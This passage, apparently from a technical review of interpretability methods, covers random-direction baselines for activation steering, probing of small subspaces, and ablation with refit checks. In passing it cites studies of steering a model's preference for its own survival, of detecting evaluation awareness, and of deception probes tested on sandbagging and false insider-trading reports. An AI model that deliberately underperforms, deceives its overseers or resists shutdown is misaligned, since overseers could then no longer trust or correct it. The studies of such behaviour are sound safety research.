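About a quarter of the sign-randomised draws had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the tested direction, which would essentially never happen with isotropic directions. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. The four draws that beat the tested direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it.

To see where the alignment comes from, let $\Delta_i$ be the paired contrasts and $u$ the unit vector along their average. A sign-randomised direction is

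$$v_\epsilon = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i \Delta_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along $u$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(\Delta_i\cdot u)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of $v_\epsilon$ is about $\mathrm{rms}(\lVert\Delta_i\rVert)/\sqrt n$. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so the factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel and its standard deviation is approximately

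$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert\Delta_i\rVert)}.$$

More pairs make the average of randomly signed contrasts shorter, but the researcher then scales it up to the same dose as the tested direction, which cancels the reduction. With a hundred times as many pairs, the component along $u$ and the total length both shrink by a factor of ten, so the cosine with $u$ is as large as before.

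$A^2$ also measures concentration, because it is the share of the contrasts' squared length that lies along their average. In the Qwen3-14B layer, $A$ was 0.606, so about 37% of the squared length lay along the tested direction.

This is a problem for testing the one-direction view. If the contrasts lie exactly on one line, like (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4, 4), $A$ is 1 and every sign-randomised direction is either the original or its negative. About half the draws then tie with the original, so the p-value is about 0.5 however well the original steers. The more concentrated the contrasts are, the harder it is for their average to outperform the sign-randomised directions.

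Luo and colleagues checked the formula on three sets of contrasts at seven layers each, all from Qwen models. $A$ predicted the simulated standard deviation of the cosine well, with a correlation of 0.979 and an average error of 0.075. The standard deviation was at least 0.44 in all 21 cases, so leakage was not limited to the layer they audited.

### Validity and what the test can distinguish

Even with leakage, the p-value of 0.0156 is valid if the two members of each pair are exchangeable, meaning that both signs would be equally likely if the labels had no bearing on the effect. The observed direction is then one of the possible sign patterns, and its chance of ranking in the top 1% is at most 1%, however similar the patterns are.

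Leakage changes how we should interpret a failure. If unrelated directions had beaten the tested one, we would have good reason to doubt that the effect depends on the direction. But if near-copies beat it, that is only evidence that its exact angle doesn't matter much.

The effects of all 960 random directions support this reading. Luo and colleagues grouped the directions by their cosine with the tested one:

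| Average cosine | Effect, as a share of the tested direction's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect depends strongly on direction, but it levels off early as the cosine increases. A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 produces nearly three quarters of the full effect.

Matching the divergence may cause much of this levelling off. Suppose that only $u$ affects the behaviour, and that for the same strength $u$ causes ten times as much divergence as the directions orthogonal to it. If the two contributions to the divergence simply add, a direction with cosine $r$ has a relative effect of

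$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/10}},$$

which is already 0.71 at $r = 0.3$. Most of such a direction is cheap, so the researcher can add a much larger multiple of it. The table therefore doesn't mean that a direction with a cosine of 0.30 would work nearly as well at the same length.

A failed test is also hard to interpret unless some directions are known to pass. Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 draws per family. A direction for continuing English text in French passed the full test in both models, including its check on the worst-affected items. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

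However, these positive controls used a different version of the sign-randomised null, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 contrasts. If every contrast is the same shift plus independent noise, balanced signs cancel the shift completely, whereas independent signs leave part of it in most draws. The null was therefore probably easier to beat for the positive controls than for the sycophancy direction. The controls show that a direction can pass the test with balanced signs, but not that one can pass with independent signs when the contrasts agree closely. None of the passes was robust to a slight departure from exchangeability.

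### Raj's controls across seven behaviours

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a result that looks much clearer. Raj steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and a preference for the model's own survival. For each behaviour, Raj used validation data to choose the layer and strength, allowing at most a small loss on three general benchmarks, and then kept those settings fixed. This gave 109 distinct interventions.

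On new questions, they raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, almost the same as the 0.125 on the validation data. Raj then compared each intervention with 20 directions from each of three null families, whose average effects were all close to zero:

| Null family | Average effect of null | Interventions that beat the null's 97.5th percentile | Same, for Llama 3.1 8B only |
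|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, matched by length | 0.001 | 96% | 91% |
| Sign-randomised, matched by length | 0.001 | 72% | 53% |
| Isotropic, matched by divergence | 0.003 | 84% | 84% |

An average near zero is weak evidence that random directions have little effect, because opposite effects cancel. A sign-randomised direction is as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, so if half the draws were exact copies of the tested direction and half were its negative, the average would still be about zero. Raj also counted an effect as positive whenever it matched the aim, whether that was to increase or decrease the behaviour. General disruption that always pushes the score one way therefore tends to cancel out too, which may be why Raj's isotropic controls averaged zero and those in the *SteerCheck* audit did not.

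The 97.5th percentiles are more informative, and the two studies' results are more similar by this measure. In both, sign-randomised directions were the hardest to beat. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17 of the 32 interventions beat them by Raj's standard. Matching isotropic directions by divergence instead of length also reduced the number of interventions that beat them, from 105 to 92 of 109, as we would expect if random directions of equal length perturb the model less.

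Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the thresholds. Only 1.25% of sign-randomised draws beat the direction in Qwen3-14B, so the direction would have cleared a threshold at the 97.5th percentile. If Luo and colleagues had used 20 draws, there would have been a 78% chance that none beat it. But with 20 draws, none of Raj's individual interventions could have met the threshold of 0.01, so Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive.

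The controls also differed. The sycophancy direction failed to beat a control that combined random signs with matched divergence, and Raj used no control of that kind. But Raj covered 28 model-behaviour pairs, while the main audit by Luo and colleagues covered one. Together, the studies are good evidence that difference-of-means directions usually steer better than unrelated random ones, but the evidence is mixed on whether they steer better than other combinations of the same contrasts.

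Raj also tested whether the angle between two behaviours' directions predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. At seven depths in each model, Raj steered along each direction at 20% of the residual stream's typical length and measured the other six behaviours, making 1,176 measurements in all. The cosine similarity between two directions and the effect of steering had a rank correlation of 0.29. Relabelling the seven behaviours in all 5,040 possible ways gave a p-value of 0.0002, the smallest this test can give, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

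When signs were ignored, though, the correlation was only 0.04. The angle helps somewhat to predict whether a second behaviour will rise or fall, but hardly at all to predict by how much. These side effects averaged 0.036 in size about two fifths of the way through the models and at most 0.016 at the other depths.

The *SteerCheck* audit compared sign-randomised directions with a direction already known to control the behaviour. Their cosines with that direction ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their effects. A small cosine between two different behaviours' directions is much less informative, because it doesn't determine how strongly later layers respond to either direction.

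### Random directions with effects of their own

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* proposes three conditions for causal claims about a direction. Steering along the direction must favour the target over an alternative (Paris over Tokyo, for example), steering along the alternative's direction must do the reverse, and steering along random directions must not favour the target. The first two conditions are sensible, but the third is too strict if it means that random directions must have no effect. The sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B would fail that version, even though its effect was nearly four times the isotropic average.

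A steering vector can also outperform a random direction without being specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model towards putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model towards translating English into Spanish. They compared each result with the effect of copying activations from a correct run into the chosen layer and every later one. In Qwen, the steering vector produced 54% of that effect and a random vector of the same length produced 17.5%, but three structured comparison directions, also of the same length, produced 61 to 67%. Llama responded selectively to its task vector.

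The steering vectors in that experiment were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At such lengths, many structured directions may change Qwen's behaviour even though they would have little effect at a natural scale.

Training can also make a random direction effective. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple of a direction everywhere. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead learn a multiplier that depends on the current activation:

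$$h' = h + (a\cdot h + b)\,v,$$

where training on a few example answers sets $a$ and $b$ separately for each layer while $v$ stays fixed. They compared directions taken from probes with random directions on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic and refusal. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | Probe direction, fixed multiplier | Random direction, fixed multiplier | Probe direction, learned multiplier | Random direction, learned multiplier |
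|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 32% | 87% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 25% | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 36% | 88% | 66% |

In Qwen, a random direction with a learned multiplier did better than a probe direction with a fixed one. The multiplier's vector $a$ has as many entries as the activation, so training can determine when the intervention takes effect even if the direction itself has no particular meaning. Researchers who train any part of an intervention therefore need to train the same part for every random direction. Otherwise, they would attribute the learned multiplier's effect to the direction.

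The scoring method can also create apparent effects. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B with features from a sparse autoencoder and asked a language model to describe the most coherent change in the outputs. A judge asked that question will often find some change to describe, so comparing the rates for real features and random vectors matters more than any single description. Random vectors also produced visible changes, but 69 to 85% of them had effects too weak or inconsistent to classify, compared with 21 to 26% of the real features.

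### What one random direction can control for

Many experiments include just one random direction. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used a probe direction to change how many events in OLMo's stories involved relationships between characters. They generated 100 stories for each condition and strength. The table gives the change in the share of such events, in percentage points:

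| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | One random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Steering along the random direction lowers the score even though it doesn't target social events. Damage to the stories could be enough to cause this, since a story with no events counts as zero. Relative to the random direction, at a strength of 16, steering towards social events raises the score by 23.7 points and steering away lowers it by 17.8. Steering towards social events therefore works better than the comparison with unsteered stories suggests, and steering away works less well.

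However, a single random direction can't show how much random directions vary. With one draw, the p-value for the probe direction can't fall below 0.5, even with thousands of stories. More stories only make it clearer that these two vectors differ. Jung and colleagues describe the single direction as a limited control. They also made the random direction orthogonal to the probe direction and added it with only one sign, so its negative might have raised the score.

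*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) steers refusal by rotating activations within a plane. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models tested, so it is unlikely that rotation by itself usually changes refusal. To tell whether the sixth model's result is unusual, we would need to compare it with a distribution of results from random planes in that model.

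### Confounds that random directions miss

Even thousands of random directions can't show which difference between the two sides of a contrast produces the effect. In the contrasts behind the Qwen3-14B direction, every answer on the anti-sycophantic side began with "No" and every answer on the other side with "Yes". A direction that simply favours "No" could beat all three null families. The fixed wording also makes it impossible to check exchangeability with respect to the first word.

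Luo and colleagues checked for this kind of confound by asking about each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, by more than the margin they had set in advance. The direction seemed to make the model oppose the user whether the user was right or wrong. In the fourth case, the model's accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, even though the score improved.

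*What Does Activation Steering Control?* describes a similar problem with answer letters. The researchers built directions from questions in which A stood for taboo behaviour, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters but kept the same directions. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still favoured the target answer's original letter by 3.00 on a log-probability scale, but moved the model away from the target's meaning by 0.33. These figures are averages over four models, after subtracting the effects of random directions of the same length.

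The result varied with the task. On a dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning of the answers more than their letters. Reassigning the letters is easy because it needs no new directions. It also tests whether steering favours a letter regardless of what the answer means, a possibility that random vectors can't rule out, however many are used.

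## Does a small subspace predict behaviour as well as a probe on the full activation?

If a behavioural signal lies in a small subspace, a classifier that uses only that subspace should detect the behaviour about as well as a direct probe, which uses the full activation. Researchers can test this without changing the model. But a good score in a small subspace is weak evidence on its own, because a probe can separate two classes that are very far apart in almost any subspace.

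### Setting up the comparison

The researcher first divides the labelled examples into training and test sets, keeping both members of each pair on the same side, and uses only the training set to choose the subspace. For each size $k$, the researcher then trains a probe on each of these inputs and scores all of them on the same test examples:

- the proposed $k$-dimensional subspace
- the top $k$ principal components
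- $k$ random directions
- the full activation

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has most of these features. It studies how models represent eleven languages, using 250 maths problems, each given in all eleven. All versions of a problem stay in the same fold, so no problem is in both the training and the test data. The paper tests its own subspaces, principal components and random subspaces at eight sizes from 1 to 100 dimensions.

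It also uses the same penalty on large weights for every probe. Such a penalty favours high-variance directions, so it is safer to tune it separately for each input, using only the training data.

Even a well-tuned direct probe can lose to a small subspace that contains no extra information, because it has more weights to estimate. Suppose two equally common classes lie $\delta$ noise standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction, and a $k$-dimensional subspace contains the whole difference. A difference-of-means classifier trained on $n$ examples in that subspace has an accuracy of about

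$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4k/n}}\right).$$

With $\delta = 4$ and 400 examples, accuracy is 98% using ten dimensions and 86% using all 4,096. Increasing the number of examples to 10,000 raises the full activation's accuracy to 97%, but a heavier regularisation penalty wouldn't help, because it pushes the probe towards the same difference-of-means classifier.

### A two-class probe always reads one direction

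A linear probe for $K$ classes gives each class $c$ a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, and its predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting the average weight vector $\bar w$ from every $w_c$ therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. The $K$ vectors $w_c - \bar w$ sum to zero, so they span at most $K - 1$ dimensions.

A linear probe with two classes uses at most one direction, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ between the classes' weight vectors. This holds for a probe that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, whether the model represents sycophancy in one dimension or five hundred. The probe's use of a single direction is therefore not evidence that the model's representation is one-dimensional.

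In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify which of 11 positions in a prompt held the answer. Such a probe can read at most ten directions, and training noise will usually make its weights span all ten, so finding ten is not a discovery. Comparing the subspaces of two probes requires a chance value for subspaces with the same number of directions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) simulated such a value in about 4,000 dimensions and found that random subspaces lay at an average angle of 88.7°, almost orthogonal.

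Comparing a subspace with the full activation therefore tests whether the subspace contains the direction the probe needs, not how many dimensions the behaviour has. A subspace built around the probe's own weights passes automatically, but one taken from different data or chosen without labels could fail. Looking for several dimensions requires labels for different varieties of the behaviour. For example, a probe that distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal from one another and from compliance could use up to 11 directions.

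### What the patterns mean

| Result on test examples | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Proposed subspace matches the full activation, and random subspaces do much worse | The subspace contains most of the signal that a linear probe can read |
| Top principal components also match it | The signal is in high-variance directions, and the proposed subspace has no clear advantage |
| Random subspaces also match it | The classes are so far apart that the test can't locate the signal |
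| Proposed subspace does worse than the full activation | The subspace leaves out part of the signal |
| Proposed subspace does better than the full activation | The full probe had too little data or a poor penalty, or test examples influenced the choice of subspace |

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) appears to show the second pattern. It scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example from one class scores higher than a random one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the first 64 principal components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 in every model and layer.

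However, those probes used the difference of means, which necessarily gave the discarded components little weight. A gap of $g$ between the means adds $g^2/4$ to a component's variance, so a low-variance component must have a small gap. A trained probe can amplify a small but reliable difference, so it might have found something useful in the discarded components.

Top principal components can also miss a signal almost completely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a word came from. Probes on the full activation were at least 96% accurate in every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and several other models, probes on the components that held 98% of the variance were about 9% accurate, roughly chance, while probes on the remaining 2% of the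 variance were at least 99% accurate. This didn't happen in any layer of two other model families, OPT and XGLM. If massive activations dominate the variance, one or two directions can hold 98% of it, and a probe limited to those directions would have little information to use.

A poor result for principal components therefore doesn't show that a signal needs many dimensions. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* makes a similar comparison for predicting brain activity from a language model's activations. Directions fitted to the brain data performed best with tens of dimensions, while principal components generally needed hundreds to do as well. The fitted subspaces also often beat a penalised regression on the full activation.

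*Beyond Language* (2026) reports the last pattern in the table, using probes that identify concepts expressed in different formats. In all five models tested, probes on a ten-dimensional subspace were 8 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes on the full activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 71.9%. Discarding dimensions can't add information, so the gain must have another source. The ten dimensions are principal components of the average activations for each concept, so they already use the labels. If those averages included the test examples, some of the gain is leakage. Otherwise, it probably reflects how much easier it is to train a probe with ten inputs than with thousands.

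### How well random subspaces do

Let $m$ be the difference between two class means and $P$ the projection onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace. The average of $P$ over all such subspaces treats every direction alike, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Each $P$ has trace $k$ and the identity has trace $d$, so the multiple is $k/d$. Since $\lVert Pm\rVert^2 = m^\top P m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pm\rVert^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

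The distance between the classes therefore shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the noise is isotropic, we can put $f = k/d$ into the earlier formula for the accuracy that a share $f$ of the squared length supports. Classes $\delta$ noise units apart in the full space then allow an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,\delta\sqrt{k/d}\right).$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 64$, the factor is 1/8. A separation of 10 falls to 1.25, which gives 73% accuracy, and a separation of 32 falls to 4, which gives 98%.

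| Random dimensions out of 4,096 | Accuracy if $\delta = 10$ | Accuracy if $\delta = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62% | 84% |
| 64 | 73% | 98% |
| 256 | 89% | 99.997% |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | over 99.999% |
| 4,096 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

A well-trained direct probe would score almost 100% in both cases, so its accuracy can't distinguish them. For $\delta = 32$, a typical random 64-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions predicts the behaviour with 98% accuracy. The accuracy of random subspaces is useful partly because it shows how far apart the classes are.

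Single random directions are a much easier baseline to beat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions trained to distinguish evaluations from ordinary use with ten random directions per layer in six models. The trained directions had an AUROC of at least 0.7, while the random ones stayed close to 0.5. Even with a separation of 10, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically score only 0.54, or 0.46 if it pointed the other way.

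Larger random subspaces can match the full activation on real data. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how closely similarities between demographic groups in a model's activations matched those in survey data. It used some prompt templates to choose the best of 33 residual-stream layers and the best of 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of those layers, then scored both on other templates. The random projections scored within 0.03 of the full layers on all six types of identity. The best of 1,024 attention heads, which also have 128 dimensions each, beat both every time. Having more candidates to choose from can't explain the heads' advantage, because the paper searched just as many random projections.

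*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping only the first eight coordinates, 0.2% of the total, reduced classification accuracy very little for two text embedding models. Unless training favoured those coordinates, the obvious explanation is that the signal is large and spread across many coordinates, as in the earlier 768-coordinate example.

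### A check in GPT-2

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, checked the $\sqrt{k/d}$ rule in the middle of GPT-2 Small, where $d = 768$. Bell measured distances between the activations of different prompts, not between classes of behaviour. The "behaviour" subspace was spanned by the $k$ directions to which the model's prediction error was most sensitive, and the "identity" subspace was everything orthogonal to it. The table gives the percentage of the full-space distance that each subspace preserved. The last column gives the rule's prediction for the identity subspace, which has $d - k$ dimensions.

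| $k$ | Rule for $k$ dimensions | Random | Behaviour | Identity | Rule for $768 - k$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.4% | 18.9% | 18.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| 64 | 28.9% | 28.0% | 27.4% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 39.4% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| 256 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 83.7% | 81.6% |

The random subspaces followed the rule to within 2 percentage points, and the behaviour subspace did no better. Bell concludes that only the identity subspace preserves much more distance than chance, but he compares this subspace, which has $768 - k$ dimensions, with random subspaces of $k$ dimensions. At $k = 128$, the identity subspace has 640 dimensions and preserves 92.0% of the distance, while a random subspace of that size would preserve 91.3%. The identity subspace is therefore only slightly better than chance at each size.

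The experiment supports the rule for distances, but accuracy also depends on the noise. Real activations have very uneven noise, so besides using the formula, researchers should train probes on random subspaces, including covariance-matched ones.

### One direction against 1,024 dimensions

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports that one dimension predicts exactly as well as the full activation. The study used Qwen3-0.6B and 400 prompts, half of them maths problems that call for reasoning and half factual questions that call for recall. At each of 28 layers, Nabi compared the difference of means with a logistic-regression probe on all 1,024 dimensions, using the same five-fold cross-validation for both.

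| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, best layer | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Full probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Word frequencies | 96.00% | 0.991 |
| Prompt length | 64.75% | 0.665 |
| Full probe with shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.482 |

An accuracy of 99.75% means one error in 400, so the scores are too close to 100% to show whether the full activation separates the classes by a wider margin than the single direction does.

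The tie between the full probe and the single projection shows that the difference of means was a good choice of direction for these prompts, but it is compatible with any number of underlying features. Nabi treats the tie as evidence against several directions, arguing that if length, topic and format each had their own direction, the full probe would combine them and beat any single projection. But a single projection can combine them too. If the classes differ by $a$ in topic and by $b$ in format, the difference of means is $a + b$, one direction that contains both signals. The full probe also ends up with one direction, by the $K - 1$ bound.

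The length control was necessary because length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy in an earlier version with different prompts. Matching each maths problem to a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples, so Nabi drew on more datasets and matched the overall distributions of length instead. Length alone then gave 64.75%, but word frequencies still gave 96%. Nabi treats this as a central limitation and claims only that one direction separates these two groups of prompts. The study also covers only one small model and doesn't test whether the direction works on other tasks.

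Directions that classified almost perfectly could still differ. The cosine similarity between the difference of means and the full probe's weights fell to about 0.73 in the middle layers, where both classified almost perfectly. In a version of the model with further reinforcement learning, new probes were still almost perfect, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the original ones.

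### Surface cues and control tasks

A probe can score highly by recognising words, punctuation or sentence structure that correlate with a behaviour. Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 7B show how strong these cues can be. Researchers computed each direction as the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts, for seven kinds of harm at 39 training checkpoints. Near initialisation, when the model had learned essentially nothing about harm, the directions already separated new harmful and harmless prompts from the same sources with an AUROC of around 0.9.

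The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. Early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. In a stricter test, the harmless prompts were copies of harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, and the untrained model scored close to chance. Paraphrasing just the harmless copies brought high early scores back, so sentence structure was also a cue. A small subspace and a full probe could both have used these cues, in which case equal scores would not be evidence about harmfulness.

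An older worry was that a probe might learn the task from its training data even if the model didn't represent the property in any useful way. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to test for this, at a time when most probing work concerned grammar. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so every "run" might be in class 3 and every "table" in class 1. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

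Nabi's test differs from a control task because it shuffles labels separately for every example. No rule connects the training labels to the test labels, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance. The test can expose leakage between the two sets, but it can't measure how much a probe memorises. A closer equivalent of a control task for a behaviour would assign each topic a random label and use it for every prompt on that topic. If a full probe learned these labels easily and a ten-dimensional probe couldn't, equal accuracy on the real task would be better evidence for the ten-dimensional probe.

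A test with shuffled labels can also mislead if it reports only an average. In 20 runs with randomly swapped labels, the OLMo harmfulness directions had an average AUROC of 0.51, but individual runs late in training scored far above or below that. A random split usually puts slightly more harmful prompts on one side, so the direction keeps a small part of the real difference between harmful and harmless prompts. When the two classes are far apart, that part is enough to separate them, with harmful prompts scoring either higher or lower than harmless ones.

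Control tasks don't detect surface cues, because a probe can have high selectivity and still rely on the wording of harmful prompts. A better check is a baseline that uses only the text. *Readable, Faithful, Used* removed the similarity that a separate text-embedding model found between the names of demographic groups, and its best attention head still clearly matched the survey data for five of the six types of identity.

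### When the prompts change

New prompts are a harder test than held-out examples from the same dataset. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) trained a probe to tell whether Gemma 4 E2B's answers about cooking were correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 prompts, but 0.516 on 193 new cooking prompts written by a different language model. The drop is about 2.4 standard errors, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it. The share of correct answers also fell from 58% to 28.5%, so the new prompts were probably harder.

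Sadasivan now recommends five checks: cross-validation, newly generated prompts, probes for related traits, an average over several layers, and a second model. Averaging the last four layers raised the AUROC on new prompts only to 0.557, and results on a second model were also near chance. A small subspace could therefore match the full activation and still not predict behaviour usefully.

Detectors that use a smaller subspace sometimes transfer better to other models. *HalluWord* (2026) trained a detector of hallucinated words on one vision-language model and transferred it to five others. Increasing the number of principal components from 128 to 512 slightly improved detection in the original model, from 68.0 to 68.3 on a 100-point scale, but reduced the average for the other five from 49.4 to 47.0. One of the five accounts for about 60% of the drop, and each size had only one training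 run, so the evidence for an ideal size is weak.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found much larger gains. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on other kinds of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). They also trained probes on selected principal components of the role-playing activations:

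| Input to the probe | Labels used to train it | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | Role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | Role-playing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 components chosen using labels from the new task | Role-playing | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Top 100 components | The new task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The full probe did poorly because it had learned a direction that worked for role-playing but not elsewhere. The activations did contain the information needed for the new task, since the top 100 components were enough for a probe trained on it. Choosing components with labels from the new task worked much better than taking the same number in order of variance or taking those that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily.

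Yoo and Skapars point out that the result in the third row is an upper bound. Choosing which of 100 components to keep by testing them on the new task is a crude way of training on that task. The 19 components are better evidence that a small subspace can generalise, because the language model selected them using descriptions of role-playing examples, without access to the new tasks. They also outperformed the other 81 components on every test. As a further control, comparing them with many random sets of 19 from the same 100 components would show how much of the improvement comes from the descriptions and how much from using fewer dimensions.

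## Does removing the subspace remove the behaviour?

Steering tests only whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. Ablation is meant to test whether the information is necessary for the behaviour. It can do this only if it makes the information unavailable to the model, but deleting a direction often leaves the information intact.

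### The refit check

Suppose a model stores a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, in two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses only the first. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The behaviour disappears if later layers use only the first coordinate, and doesn't change if they use only the second. Because $y$ is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

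In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses this example to argue that every ablation needs a refit check. Jiang trained 60 small sequence models, with four training runs for each combination of five designs and three formal tasks. The tasks were tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are shuffled, and counting open brackets. The designs were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs. All the models had four layers and $d = 128$.

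The refitted probes almost always recovered their accuracy. For transformers on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. For Mamba on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 models, the refitted probe's accuracy after removing one direction was within 0.02 of the original. Refitted probes also recovered when Jiang removed all $K - 1$ directions that a $K$-class probe uses.

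The effect on the models' own performance varied much more. Removing the probe's direction reduced transformers' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9% on parity and the shuffling task. The label was still readable after each removal, so the results support neither part of the usual interpretation, that the models need the label for brackets but not for the other two tasks.

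| Refitted probe | Behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Unchanged | The ablation didn't remove the information, so it didn't test necessity |
| Still accurate | Fails | The model relied on the deleted direction, or the ablation damaged it in some other way |
| At chance | Unchanged | The model doesn't need the information at this point, or has it in a form that the probe can't read |
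| At chance | Fails, but survives control ablations | The model probably needs the information at this point |

A refitted probe can also fail when the information is still there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit truthfully to allies and its opposite to rivals. A probe trained to read the bit on prompts from allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on prompts from rivals, but one trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either one. The training data for a refit check should therefore include the contexts in which the researcher measures the behaviour.

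### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep deleting directions until no probe works. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear probe for the label.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. Its direction will be at right angles to the earlier ones.
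4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the budget of directions runs out.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned INLP into a test of behaviour. It erased grammatical properties from BERT's activations, passed the edited activations through the rest of the model, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. In the main experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so accuracy started at 94%. Erasing detailed parts of speech meant removing 585 of the 768 directions, which cut accuracy to 12%, while removing 585 random directions cut it to 56%.

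Probes could detect other properties that the model apparently did not use. A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After that property was erased, the model still predicted words with 94% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much erasing the property affected word prediction.

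Elazar and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the later layers. If the erasure removed only that property, performance should recover. Performance recovered for parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations. Erasing those relations had meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, so some loss of other information was to be expected.

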